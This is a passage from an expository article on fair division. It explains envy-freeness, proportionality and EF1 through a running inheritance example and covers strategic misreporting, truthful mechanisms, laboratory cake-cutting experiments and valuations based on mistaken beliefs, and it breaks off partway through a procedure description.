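# Envy-freeness and proportionality when valuations are false, mistaken, adapted, influenced or inferred

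## What envy-freeness and proportionality guarantee

Fair division is the study of how to share goods among people who want different things. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, trace its mathematics to work by Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in the 1940s. The Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania uses a fair division method to assign places on its courses, and the website Spliddit has offered methods for splitting rent, taxi fares and goods.

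The two main standards of fairness in the field are envy-freeness and proportionality. A division is *envy-free* if nobody values another person's share above their own. It is *proportional* if each of n people receives at least one nth of the total value. Both standards guarantee something to each individual, measured by that person's own valuation of the goods, and neither restricts where the valuation comes from. Someone who lies about their wants, misjudges the goods or has learned to want little therefore gets a guarantee that is mathematically as good as anyone else's.

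The word "envy" is slightly misleading, because in fair division it means only that a person prefers someone else's bundle to their own, without implying the unattractive feeling the word usually describes. Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, concedes that a more neutral term might be more accurate but keeps the usual one. Thomson credits the economist Duncan Foley with making the criterion known in 1967, although Jan Tinbergen had described it in 1953 after conversations with the physicist Ehrenfest.

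### The definitions, and an inheritance

Let M be the set of goods. A *valuation* vᵢ is a function that gives the value person i attaches to each bundle of goods. The empty bundle is worth 0, and extra goods never make a bundle worth less. A valuation is *additive* if a bundle is worth the sum of its items, and from here on valuations are additive unless the text says otherwise. The *allocator*, which may be a person, an algorithm or an AI system, decides who gets what and so produces an allocation: person 1 gets bundle A₁, person 2 gets A₂, and so on up to Aₙ, with no item going to two people. The two standards are then:

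- Envy-freeness (EF): vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every pair of people i and j.
- Proportionality: vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(M)/n for every person i.

Suppose Ana and Ben inherit four items, and each spreads 100 points over them.

| | Piano | Car | Painting | Tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 100 |

Ana gets the piano and the painting, and Ben gets the car and the tools. Ana values her share at 60 and Ben's at 40. Ben values his share at 65 and Ana's at 35. Neither envies the other, and each has more than half of the total by their own valuation. The *margin*, how much more a person values their own share than the other's, is 20 for Ana and 30 for Ben.

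The two shares add up to 125 points out of 100 because Ana and Ben have different valuations. If their valuations were identical, the total would be exactly 100. Discover's *Dividing the Spoils* explains that parts often add up to more than the whole when each owner values their own part.

More than one division can be envy-free. Of the sixteen ways to divide the four items between Ana and Ben, three are envy-free. Besides the division above, Ana could take the piano and the car (70 for her, 55 for Ben), or the car and the painting (50 for her, 60 for Ben). This last division is envy-free even though both heirs would do better under the first, which gives Ana 60 and Ben 65.

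### When one standard implies the other

If valuations are additive and the allocator hands out everything, every envy-free division is also proportional. Take any person i. Since i envies nobody, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) holds for each of the n shares, i's own included. Adding up these n inequalities gives

n · vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(A₁) + vᵢ(A₂) + … + vᵢ(Aₙ) = vᵢ(M),

and dividing by n gives proportionality.

The equality depends on both assumptions, that every item is allocated and that valuations are additive. Suppose the allocator gives Ana only the car, gives Ben only the tools, and discards the piano and the painting. Ana values the car at 30 and the tools at 10, and Ben values the tools at 40 and the car at 25. Neither envies the other, but neither receives the 50 that proportionality requires. Without additivity, the equality can fail even when everything is allocated. If two people each receive one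 shoe of a pair, worth 10 together and nothing apart, neither envies the other, but each receives less than the proportional share of 5.

With three or more people, a proportional division need not be envy-free. In an example from Amanatidis and colleagues, one of three people values four goods at 10, 6, 6 and 8, a total of 30. She receives the first good, which is exactly a third of the total. A second person receives the two middle goods, which the first person values at 12. Each of the three gets 10 out of 30 by their own valuation, so the division is proportional, but the first person still envies the second. Proportionality guarantees her a third of the total value but does not guarantee that the others split the rest evenly.

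With two heirs, envy-freeness and proportionality are equivalent, because Ben gets whatever Ana does not. Ana's share is worth at least half of the total to her exactly when it is worth at least as much as Ben's.

### Goods that come whole

An allocator can adjust the pieces of a cake or a sum of money, but can't divide a piano. If two people want a single indivisible item, one of them gets nothing and envies the other. Some larger collections of indivisible items do have an envy-free or proportional division, but Amanatidis and colleagues note that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast on every large case.

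Researchers therefore work with weaker standards. The commonest is *envy-freeness up to one good* (EF1), which Eric Budish defined formally in 2011. For every pair i and j, either Aⱼ is empty or it contains some good g such that

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ without g).

Agent i may envy agent j, but only if removing one item from j's bundle would eliminate the envy. The removal is hypothetical, so j keeps the item.

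Suppose Ana gets the piano and the tools, and Ben gets the car and the painting. Ana values each pile at 50, so she doesn't envy Ben. Ben values his own pile at 40 and Ana's at 60, so he envies her. Without the tools, Ana's pile would be worth only 20 to him, so the division is EF1. Ben may still be unhappy, since he wants the tools most. Amanatidis and colleagues make the same complaint about EF1 in general, that under EF1 a division can count as fair to someone who has lost out on a house.

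The allocator can always achieve EF1, for example by round-robin, in which people take turns picking their favourite remaining item. Someone who picks earlier in the order never envies someone who picks later, because she chooses before him in every round. The later picker may envy the earlier one, but only because of the earlier one's first pick. If that item is set aside, the later picker chooses first in every round. If Ben starts, the order of picks is tools, piano, car, painting, which produces the 65 and 60 division. If Ana starts, she gets the piano and the car. Both results are fully envy-free, which round-robin does not guarantee.

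### Divide-and-choose

In divide and choose, the best-known procedure with a guarantee for each person, one person divides the goods into two piles, the other chooses a pile, and the divider keeps the one left. The allocator doesn't have to do any arithmetic. In Genesis, Abraham splits the land and lets Lot pick a side. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea has a similar procedure, in which a state that applies to mine the seabed must propose two areas of equal estimated value, and the International Seabed Authority picks the one to reserve for developing states.

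The proof has a part for each role. Take first a good that people can cut anywhere, such as a cake.

The divider can cut so that, by her own valuation, the two pieces X and Y are each worth half of the whole. Whichever piece the chooser takes, the divider is left with half, and she values the other piece no more than her own.

The values the chooser assigns to the two pieces add up to his value for the whole, so at least one piece is worth at least half to him. He takes the piece he values more, so he gets at least half and does not envy the divider.

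A divider who cuts evenly by her own valuation gets exactly half, while the chooser gets half or more. The divider's part of the proof assumes that she cuts this way, but if she knows the chooser's tastes, she can sometimes gain by cutting unevenly.

Ana happens to be able to split the four inherited items into two piles she values at 50 each, the car with the painting and the piano with the tools. Ben takes the second pile, which is worth 60 to him, and Ana keeps the first. This division is envy-free, but both are worse off than under another division that would have given Ana 60 and Ben 65, because the procedure guarantees each person a minimum and does not search for the best division above it.

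If Ben divides, the guarantee weakens. He cannot split his values of 20, 25, 15 and 40 evenly, and the closest he can get is the piano and the car (45) against the painting and the tools (55). Ana takes the first pile, which is worth 70 to her. That leaves Ben with 55, but before she chose he could count on only 45. The 45 is his *maximin share*, the most a person can secure by dividing the goods into as many piles as there are people and then receiving the worst pile. Amanatidis and colleagues present it as a generalisation of the reasoning behind divide-and-choose, suited to goods that cannot be split.

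Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, illustrated perfect procedural justice with a cake whose cutter takes the last piece. Under perfect procedural justice, a procedure is sure to produce an outcome that meets an independent standard of fairness. Rawls's standard was equal division, not each person's own valuation.

### What the proof does not need

Each part of the proof uses only one person's valuation. If Ana divides evenly, she gets 50 whatever Ben's valuation is, so she does not need to know what he wants or believe what he says about it.

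The proof also does not compare one person's welfare with another's. The inequality vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) has the same person's valuation on both sides. If Ben had used a scale of 1,000 points instead of 100, his figures on both sides would be ten times larger and the verdict would be the same. For the same reason, Ben's 65 and Ana's 60 do not show that Ben did better out of the inheritance. As a matter of method, the theory Thomson surveys relies on people's preferences alone and leaves out any measure of how strongly one person feels compared with another. An allocator using it never has to decide whether Ben's pleasure in the tools outweighs Ana's in the piano. The drawback is that the test also ignores need. If Ana is destitute and Ben is rich, the verdict is the same as if their positions were reversed, so long as the valuations stay the same.

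The procedure does not depend on any view of what is valuable, which is much of its appeal to people who want an AI system to serve users who disagree. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, observes that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about value. Designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose that doctrine on everyone who rejects it, and he thinks that with a powerful technology this could lead to domination. So he asks whether there is a fair way to choose principles when people disagree, rather than which morality is true. His candidates are principles that different traditions already share, such as human rights; principles that people would choose without knowing their own beliefs or place in society; and voting or other ways of combining individual views. Gabriel (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, adds that telling an AI to follow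 its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, gives too little guidance when several parties are involved.

Gabriel is writing about choosing principles, not dividing goods, so his argument supports fair-division procedures only by analogy, though the analogy is close. Ana may value the piano highly while Ben thinks it nearly worthless, and divide-and-choose gives each of them a guarantee without either having to persuade the other. But the procedure is neutral only about what the items are worth. It still assumes that Ana and Ben have equal claims, that these four items are the ones to divide, and that each person's share should be judged by what that person values.

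### Four valuations

In divide-and-choose, each person acts on their own valuation. An allocator that computes the division needs the valuations as data, which it can obtain in different ways.

A person's *true valuation* is the one they actually hold at the time, whatever its causes. It can rest on a mistake, as when an heir takes a forged painting for an original. The *reported valuation* is the one the person states to the allocator. It may differ from the true one because of haste, a badly designed form or a deliberate lie. The *inferred valuation* is the one an allocator or AI model estimates from the person's behaviour, conversation or answers to queries. It can be wrong even when the person is candid because, as *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* stresses, many different sets of goals fit the same observed behaviour.

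The *reference valuation* is the one used to check the fairness guarantee. It can be any of the other three valuations or a hypothetical one, such as the preferences a person would have if rational and fully informed, which Gabriel also considers as a target for AI. A claim that a division is envy-free is incomplete without a stated reference valuation.

Suppose an AI system divides an inheritance between Ana and Ben. Ana often talks about the piano, so the system infers that she values it at 55 of her 100 points. On a form she filled in quickly, she valued it at 50. The system knows Ben's values exactly. It gives each item to whoever appears to value it more and gives ties to Ben. Ana gets the piano, and Ben gets the car, the painting and the tools. Ben values his share at 80 and hers at 20, so he has no complaint. Whether Ana has one depends on which row of the table we use for her values.

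| Ana's valuation | Piano | Car | Painting | Tools | Her share against Ben's | Envy-free for Ana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 against 60 | No |
| Reported | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 50 against 50 | Yes, with no margin |
| Inferred | 55 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 55 against 45 | Yes, with a margin of 10 |

Every row has the same allocation and correct arithmetic. The division is envy-free and proportional under the inferred and reported valuations. Under the true valuation it is neither, but it is still EF1, because without the car Ben's pile would be worth only 30 to Ana.

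## When the stated valuations are false

An allocator works from the valuations people report, and people can lie. But if the division is envy-free by the reports, anyone who reported truthfully envies no one, whatever the others reported. Write v̂ᵢ for person i's reported valuation. Envy-freeness by the reports means that v̂ᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ v̂ᵢ(Aⱼ) for every j. If i told the truth, v̂ᵢ = vᵢ, so the inequality also holds for her true valuation. No one else's report appears in the inequality. The same argument covers proportionality and EF1.

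Other people's lies can still change which division the allocator picks. Suppose that, given honest reports, the allocator would give Ana the piano and the painting (60 to her) and Ben the car and the tools (65 to him). Ana instead reports 48 points for the piano, 48 for the car, 1 for the painting and 3 for the tools, while Ben stays honest. The only one of the sixteen possible divisions that is now envy-free by the reports gives Ana the piano and the car, and Ben the painting and the tools. Ana's true value rises to 70 and Ben's falls to 55. No lie by Ana could leave Ben with less than 50, because such a division would not be envy-free by his own report.

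Ana has given up her protection, because the allocator now checks her share against numbers she made up. She reported values for the car and the tools that total 51, but they are worth only 40 to her. If Ben had wanted the piano and the painting, the allocator could have left her with the car and the tools.

### The divider's gamble

In divide-and-choose, nobody reports numbers, but the divider can misrepresent her values through her choice of cut. If Ana cuts honestly, she gets 50 and Ben gets 60, as before.

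If Ana knows Ben's values, she can do better by putting the piano with the car and the painting with the tools. Ben values these piles at 45 and 55, so he takes the painting and the tools and leaves her with 70, the most any cut can give her. Neither envies the other, though Ben gets 5 points less than under the honest cut.

If Ana has misjudged Ben and he takes the piano and the car, she is left with 30 and envies him. Let p be the probability that Ben takes the painting and the tools. The uneven cut is then worth 70p + 30(1 − p) to Ana on average, which beats a certain 50 only if p is more than one half. A safer uneven cut pairs the piano with the painting. Ben prefers the other pile by 65 to 35, and Ana gets 60. Under the first cut, moving 6 of Ben's points from one pile to the other would reverse his choice, but under the safer cut almost 15 could move without changing it.

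### Why honesty is hard to enforce

A procedure is *truthful* if nobody can ever gain by misreporting. *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division* (Garg, Narayan and Shen, 2026) cites a 2004 result by Richard Lipton and colleagues that no truthful procedure without randomness can always find an envy-free division when one exists.

The inheritance shows why, because one of the two heirs can gain by lying to any procedure that always finds an envy-free division. The three envy-free divisions are worth 70, 60 and 50 to Ana and, in the same order, 55, 65 and 60 to Ben. If honest reports lead to a division that gives Ana less than 70, she can send the false report described above, which leaves the division worth 70 to her as the only candidate. A truthful procedure would therefore have to pick that division when both heirs report honestly. But then Ben can report 48 points each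 for the car and the tools, 3 for the piano and 1 for the painting. Only the two divisions that he truly values at 65 and 60 are then envy-free by the reports, so he gets more than the 55 he would get by reporting honestly.

*Allocating Indivisible Goods to Strategic Agents* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier proof, by some of the same researchers, that no truthful procedure always produces even an EF1 division when there are two people and more than four goods. The fraction of the maximin share that a truthful procedure can guarantee also shrinks as the number of goods grows. These results apply to additive valuations and to procedures that hand out every good without using payments. If payments are allowed, an allocator can charge people for the losses their reports cause others, which is how some auctions make honest bidding worthwhile.

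### When everyone lies well

A procedure that cannot prevent lies may still produce a division that is fair by people's true valuations when everyone lies as skilfully as they can. Economists model that situation as an *equilibrium*, a set of reports from which no one gains by changing only their own report.

If a procedure guarantees every truthful person at least 1/n of the total value, whatever the others report, then at any equilibrium everyone gets at least 1/n by their true valuation. Each person could have reported honestly, so nobody at an equilibrium gets less than honesty would bring. Amanatidis and colleagues observe that the same argument applies to any standard that compares a person's share with a benchmark set by that person's own valuation, including the maximin share.

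A person can gain by lying and still end up envious, because a change in one person's report can also change what everyone else gets. *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou, Ortega and Segal-Halevi, 2018) gives an example using the Selfridge–Conway procedure, which divides a cake among three people. One person cuts three pieces, and another trims the best piece so that it ties with the second best. The third person chooses first, the trimmer next and the cutter last, and they then share out the trimmings separately. If the cutter cuts honestly, she gets a third of the cake by her own valuation. A well-chosen uneven cut gets her almost four ninths, but one of the others then gets a share that the cutter values at five ninths.

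For indivisible goods, most of the research concerns round-robin, with people submitting their rankings in advance. In 2021 Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues announced that every equilibrium of round-robin is EF1 by the true valuations. Their proof took a person whose report was her best response to the others and constructed an imaginary valuation under which that report would be honest. Round-robin is EF1 for anyone who reports honestly, so by the imaginary valuation she had no envy beyond what EF1 allows. The construction was meant to carry this conclusion over to her true valuation.

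The claim is false. Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues corrected it in October 2026 in *Revisiting the Fairness of Pure Nash Equilibria of Round-Robin*. The proof went through several intermediate valuations and assumed that the person's report was a best response under each of them, but this was known only for her true valuation.

Their counterexample has three people, here called Dana, Eli and Farah, who take turns picking in that order from eight goods. Dana and Farah value all the goods equally, so neither can gain by changing their report. Eli values three goods at 8, three at 5 and two at 2. In the equilibrium, he ranks the goods worth 5 first and gets all three, for a total of 15. Dana gets the three goods worth 8, and even without one of them her share is worth 16 to him. No other report would get Eli more than 15. An honest ranking would also get him 15, with one good of each kind,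 but Dana would then have two goods worth 8 to him and one worth 5. Without one of the goods worth 8, her share would be worth only 13 to him.

Two weaker guarantees still hold in every round-robin equilibrium. The allocation is ½-EF1, meaning that each person values their own share at least half as much as anyone else's share with one item removed. It is also proportional up to one good, meaning that each of the n people would have at least 1/n of the total value if they received one more item.

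In the proof of the first guarantee, person i hypothetically switches to a report that ranks all the goods in j's share first. At an equilibrium, this switch cannot get her more than she already has. The switch also changes other people's picks. Tracking these changes turn by turn shows that, apart from j's first item, which EF1 allows us to set aside, each good that i would get accounts for at most two goods in j's share. So j's share without that item is worth at most twice what i already has.

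With two people, the full EF1 guarantee holds. With more, the best possible factor lies between one half and two thirds, since some equilibria come arbitrarily close to two thirds. Round-robin always has at least one equilibrium that is fully EF1, but people may not settle on it.

*Envy-cycle elimination*, another standard way to reach EF1, fares worse. The allocator hands out items one at a time, always to someone whom nobody envies. If everyone is envied, some people must envy one another in a cycle, and the allocator gives each of them the share they envy, repeating this until there is someone whom nobody envies. With honest reports the result is EF1, because removing the last item added to a share eliminates any envy towards its holder. But a false report can change who appears to envy whom, and so who is eligible for the next item. In *Envy Cycle Elimination with Strategic Agents*, Amanatidis,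 Birmpas and Reiffenhäuser (2026) analysed several versions and found that some have no equilibrium, even with two people and at most four items. They then asked what a person who plays a best response is guaranteed, measured by their true valuation.

| Procedure | Two people | Three people | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | EF1 | ½-EF1 | ½-EF1 |
| Envy-cycle elimination, items in a fixed order | EF1 | No guarantee | No guarantee |
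| Envy-cycle elimination, recipient's preferred item | EF1 | ⅓-EF1 | No guarantee |

"No guarantee" means that the person's share may be worth an arbitrarily small fraction of the envied share, even after an item is removed from the envied share. With four or more people, this can happen at an equilibrium in every version studied. Each best responder still gets at least 1/n of their maximin share, because that benchmark does not depend on what the others receive.

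All these results assume that nobody's value for an item depends on what other people know about it. They also assume that players are skilled enough to find a best response, which is NP-hard in general for round-robin, though manageable for a fixed number of people. Equilibrium therefore describes expert players, or software agents acting for them, better than it describes a family dividing items among themselves.

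### A lottery that rewards honesty

Garg and colleagues avoid the impossibility results by using randomness and not requiring every division to be fair. Their four-step Proportional Response with Dummy mechanism is *truthful in expectation*: no one can raise the average value of their share by reporting falsely.

1. Each person reports a value for every item, and the mechanism scales each person's values so that they add up to 1.
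2. It turns the scaled values into bids, with a floor and a ceiling to keep any one bid from being extreme.
3. It sets each person's probability of getting an item. The probability rises with the logarithm of that person's bid. An imaginary extra participant, the dummy, absorbs whatever probability is left over, and the mechanism splits the dummy's part equally among the real people.
4. It holds a separate lottery for each item with those probabilities.

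The logarithm makes honesty pay. If the probabilities rose in a straight line with the bids, people would put their whole budget on their favourite item. Under the logarithm, each further point on the same item adds less. Apart from terms that a person's report cannot affect, their average value is proportional to

v₁ ln b₁ + v₂ ln b₂ + … + vₘ ln bₘ,

where m is the number of items, the v's are the true scaled values and the b's are the bids. Since the bids must add up to 1, this sum is largest when each bid equals the true value. Someone who values two items at 0.8 and 0.2 scores about −0.50 by bidding honestly and −0.54 by exaggerating to 0.9 and 0.1. The dummy makes this calculation independent of the other bids, so nobody gains by guessing what the others will do.

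Envy-freeness comes from differences in taste, because the further apart two people's valuations are, the more each expects, before the lotteries, to prefer their own share. With enough items, luck in the separate lotteries averages out, and the probability that the actual shares are envy-free approaches 1. For n people, the number of items must grow at least in proportion to n log n. Values must also be independent from one item to the next, no one's average value may approach zero, and any two people must disagree by some minimum amount on average. People's values for the same item may be correlated.

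For Ana and Ben's four heirlooms, then, the mechanism still removes the incentive to lie, but its guarantee of envy-freeness does not apply. Large collections are easier to divide without envy in any case. Garg and colleagues cite an analysis of cases that people submitted to Spliddit, in which an envy-free division existed in over 70%, and in 93% of those with at least three times as many items as people.

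### People cutting cakes in a laboratory

The final version of *Fair Cake-Cutting in Practice* (Kyropoulou et al., accepted in 2022) reports two experiments on how people behave. In the first, 133 participants at the University of Essex divided cakes with computer opponents that always played honestly, though the participants did not know this. In the second, 114 participants in Mannheim and Heidelberg played against each other.

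The cake was a line on a screen. The parts a participant wanted were marked in green and worth 120 points in total. Because the researchers assigned these values, they could measure envy using participants' true valuations, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Participants divided each cake seven times with the same opponents and saw the opponents' values before the last two rounds. The instructions suggested an honest cut but said other cuts might earn more or less. Participants' pay depended on the points they earned.

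People misreported in at least 40% of cases under every procedure, and in up to 85% under some. Selfridge–Conway was the only procedure under which honest play was consistently more common than manipulation. This led to envy, even under procedures that rule it out when everyone is honest. Envy arose in 4–7% of cases in ordinary cut-and-choose when the participant was the cutter, in 16–28% under Selfridge–Conway, and in 18–24% under a variant of cut-and-choose where both people mark their halfway point and the cake is cut midway between the marks. The computer opponents in the first experiment were honest, so the one-line proof implies that the envious participants in that experiment had not played honestly themselves.

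Procedures that guarantee only proportionality produced more envy. In the first experiment, the rate of envy was 49% for the three-person "last diminisher" procedure and 93% for a four-person procedure that repeatedly splits the cake and the group in half. In last diminisher, each person in turn may trim a piece, and the last to trim it keeps it. These figures don't isolate the effect of lying, because both procedures can leave people envious even when everyone is honest.

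Many of the lies were poor strategy. In the two-person procedures, 70–76% of participants made at least one move that was certain to hurt them, such as cutting further left after seeing the opponent take the right-hand piece. In the first experiment, manipulators did better than honest cutters in cut-and-choose, averaging 86 points to their 60, but did worse than honest participants in the variant with two marks, averaging 80 points to their 90.

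Knowing their opponents' values generally reduced participants' envy. In the first experiment in Kyropoulou and colleagues' 2018 preprint, envy fell from 8% to 4% in cut-and-choose and from 30% to 24% under Selfridge–Conway. The fall in cut-and-choose fits the theory, because a cutter who knows where the chooser is indifferent can get more than half without risking less than half. In the preprint's questionnaire, over 80% of participants rated the two cut-and-choose procedures fair or very fair, compared with less than half for the last diminisher. Even so, 48% said they would rather have bargained directly with the others, while 29% preferred one of the procedures.

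## When valuations rest on mistaken or missing information

Someone who reports honestly can still be wrong about the goods. Ben may give the painting only 15 points because he finds it dull, or because he takes it for the work of an amateur. Only the second reason is a belief that an expert could show to be false.

Most valuations mix tastes and beliefs in this way. The value someone attaches to an item is an *expected value*, the average of what it would be worth to them in each possible case, weighted by how likely they think each case is. Suppose Ben thinks there is a one in five chance that the painting is by a sought-after artist.

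| Ben's valuation | Piano | Car | Painting | Tools | His share (car, tools) | Ana's share (piano, painting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the artist is sought-after | 10 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| If not | 22.5 | 26.25 | 6.25 | 45 | 71.25 | 28.75 |
| Before he knows | 20 | 25 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 35 |

The bottom row is the valuation Ben has had all along. His 15 points for the painting, for example, are one fifth of 50 plus four fifths of 6.25. The top two rows show his tastes, and the one-in-five probability is his belief. Because his points always total 100, the other items lose points when the painting gains them.

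In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) hold that beliefs can be wrong but tastes cannot. They cite the economist Robert Aumann's remark that a person can sensibly ask an expert about probabilities, but not about what their own tastes should be.

### Before and after the facts are known

Let s stand for the facts about the goods, and vᵢ(s, A) for what bundle A is worth to person i if those are the facts. Envy-freeness then has two versions:

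- Before the facts are known: Eᵢ[vᵢ(s, Aᵢ)] ≥ Eᵢ[vᵢ(s, Aⱼ)] for every j, where Eᵢ is the average under i's own probabilities.
- After the facts are known: vᵢ(s, Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(s, Aⱼ) for every j, where s is what turns out to be true.

Suppose Ana has the piano and the painting, and Ben has the car and the tools. An auction house then attributes the painting to a sought-after artist. Ana likes the painting whoever made it, so her values don't change. But Ben now values his own share at 40 and Ana's at 60, so the division is no longer envy-free or proportional for him. It is still EF1, because he would value Ana's share at only 10 without the painting, but that comparison leaves out the item he now regrets not getting.

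Ben's margin of 30 gave him some protection. Just a rumour about the artist would not have made him envy Ana, because he would value her share above his own only if he thought the chance was above 68%.

A division that is envy-free under every possible set of facts is also envy-free before they are known, since averaging preserves the inequality. But a division that is envy-free beforehand may not be once the facts are known, as in Ben's case. One of the three envy-free divisions of the inheritance would have stayed envy-free whether or not the artist turned out to be sought-after. If Ana takes the piano and the car, and Ben the painting and the tools, Ben prefers his share by 70 to 30 if the artist is sought-after and by 51.25 to 48.75 if not. However, his share is then worth 55 to him in advance instead of 65. An allocator that knows a fact is unsettled can look for divisions of this kind.

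EF1, by contrast, can hold in every possible outcome and still fail on expected values. Suppose Ana holds two sealed boxes, one containing £100 and the other nothing, and Ben holds nothing. Once the boxes are open, setting aside the full one removes Ben's envy, so the division is EF1 whichever box it is. Before they are opened, each box has an expected value of £50 to Ben, and setting one aside still leaves Ana £50 ahead, so the division is not EF1.

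Letting people choose for themselves does not protect them from mistakes. When Ana divides the inheritance evenly by her own valuation, Ben picks the piano and the tools, which he values at 60. If the artist turns out to be sought-after, his pile is worth 30 to him and the other pile 70. The proof for divide-and-choose applies only to the valuation he had when he chose.

Fairness may depend on what people knew at the time of the division as well as on how the facts turn out. Suppose two heirs each take one of two sealed envelopes, one of which contains a cheque. Neither envies the other until the envelopes are opened. The heir with the empty envelope then does, and no division of the two envelopes could have prevented it. Tossing a coin for a single piano also leaves the loser envious, yet there may be no fairer way to allocate it. The objection to Ben's division is stronger if somebody already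 knew who the artist was and didn't tell him.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Welfare economists have argued for decades about how much weight to give a preference that rests on a doubtful belief. The debate concerns the *Pareto principle*, the principle that society should prefer one option to another if everyone does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin objects to applying it when people agree on the option but not on the reasons for it.

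Mongin's example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a rich and fast-modernising neighbour, which an international organisation will pay for. One group of citizens wants the bridge because they expect it to flood the country with foreign goods and end a way of life they dislike. The other group wants it because they expect little extra traffic, which will add some convenience without harming a way of life they love. Mongin claims that this agreement gives the organisation no reason to build. He argues that a bare preference is not a reason, so the organisation can rely only on the citizens' reasons, and those conflict. He calls such agreement *spurious unanimity*. In the standard theory of rational choice, whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree spuriously.

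Only part of this carries over to envy-freeness. Under the Pareto principle, agreement is grounds for a judgement on behalf of everyone, and the citizens must all live with the same bridge. In an envy-free division, each person gets a separate share. Ana's contentment with the piano is not evidence that Ben is well served by the tools, and neither needs to accept the other's reasons. Mongin also argues that unanimity is spurious when people agree on all the facts but want opposite things from the bridge. That argument does not extend to dividing goods, where it would count against the ordinary case in which Ana loves music and Ben loves woodwork. Their difference in tastes is harmless because their shares are separate.

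Contradictory beliefs are more troublesome. Suppose Ana and Ben care only about money and have two items to divide, a car that will sell for £8,000 and a painting that will sell for £20,000 if genuine and £1,000 if it is a copy. Ana is 80% sure the painting is genuine, so she expects £16,200 for it. Ben thinks the chance is 10% and expects £2,900. Ana takes the painting, Ben takes the car, and neither envies the other. But Ben will envy Ana if the painting turns out to be genuine, and Ana will envy Ben if it turns out to be a copy, so the allocator can tell in advance that one of them will envy the other, though not which.

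Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer a test for separating the two kinds of agreement. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana, and they swap because Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas. In another, Ann and Bill each have a dollar and bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann puts the probability at two thirds and Bill at one third. The formulas for the two trades are identical, with probabilities in the bet in place of tastes in the swap, and everyone expects to gain in both. But no single belief about the oil price would make both Ann and Bill expect to gain.

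Under their *no-betting* version of the Pareto principle, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and there is at least one belief that would lead all of them to prefer it if they shared it. This still allows some trades between people who disagree. For example, an inventor who is 90% sure of success may sell half her profits to an investor who thinks the chance is 30%, because the deal moves risk to someone willing to bear it and both would want it if they agreed on either probability.

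An analogous test for envy-freeness is whether some shared belief would leave each person strictly preferring their own share. The sale of the painting and the car fails this test. If Ana and Ben agreed on the chance that the painting is genuine, they would agree on which item was worth more, and one would envy the other. The only exception is a chance of exactly 7 in 19, where both would be indifferent. The division of the four heirlooms passes, since Ana doesn't care who the artist is and Ben is content with his share at a chance of one in five. He still becomes envious when the news comes. The test therefore detects divisions that amount to a bet but misses mistakes that nobody disputes.

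Whether beliefs deserve this separate treatment depends on what probabilities are. Gilboa and colleagues reject two views that would undermine it. On the first, people can measure probabilities as they measure lengths, so any disagreement is an error to correct before dividing anything, and the test is unnecessary. On the second, a probability is only a term in a formula that describes someone's choices, so the oil bet is no different from the fruit swap. Against these views, they point out that no agreed method yields the probability of a war in the Middle East next year, yet people criticise one another's estimates and revise their own.

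Gilboa and colleagues also defend accepting a shared belief that none of the people involved holds. Other economists propose a stricter rule, which requires the shared belief to be a mixture of the beliefs people actually have. Gilboa and colleagues reply that if each person may be mistaken, all of them may be. Their version is also more practical because it requires finding out only what the participants value, not what they believe. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, later argued that the definition may be too narrow for people who do not reason with a single set of probabilities.

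Other economists apply the Pareto principle only to people's preferences over final outcomes, and leave probabilities to the planner. Mongin endorses the objection that no outcome is really final, because each leads to further uncertain consequences. Envy-freeness judged on the facts has the same weakness. In ten years' time, scholars may reject the painting's attribution, or the artist may go out of fashion. A claim that a division is envy-free on the facts therefore needs to specify the date it applies to.

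### When each heir knows something the other does not

People's beliefs often differ because they have seen different evidence, and then even a belief they share can be wrong. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Both happen to draw white. Each reasons that the other probably drew black, so each says that the total number of white balls drawn is unlikely to be even. Someone who hears both statements can infer that both people drew white, so the total is two, an even number. If the two had told each other their conclusions, both would have changed their minds.

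*Fair Division with Interdependent Values* (Birmpas, Ezra and colleagues, 2023) studies division under these conditions, with heirs as the motivating case. Each heir has private information, called a *signal*, and the value of the goods to each heir may depend on everyone's signals. An heir can therefore gain by misleading the others about what the goods are worth. An allocation counts as fair if it is fair by the values implied by the true signals, whatever the heirs were led to believe.

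A two-heir example shows why the allocator has to ask for more than each person's own information. Ana and Ben inherit four paintings and care only about the resale value. Ana has had them appraised, and Ben knows nothing about their value. Suppose all four are worth 1. A fair procedure must give each heir something, so at an equilibrium some report by Ana gets her, say, the two landscapes and leaves Ben the two portraits. Now suppose only the landscapes are worth anything. Ana can still send the same report and get both landscapes, so at any equilibrium she has them and Ben has two worthless portraits. Ben has no information to report, so nothing he says can change the result.

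Birmpas and colleagues solve this by asking each person to report their own signal and also to guess the other's. In their version of divide-and-choose, the procedure works as follows:

1. Ana, the cutter, reports her signal and her guess of Ben's.
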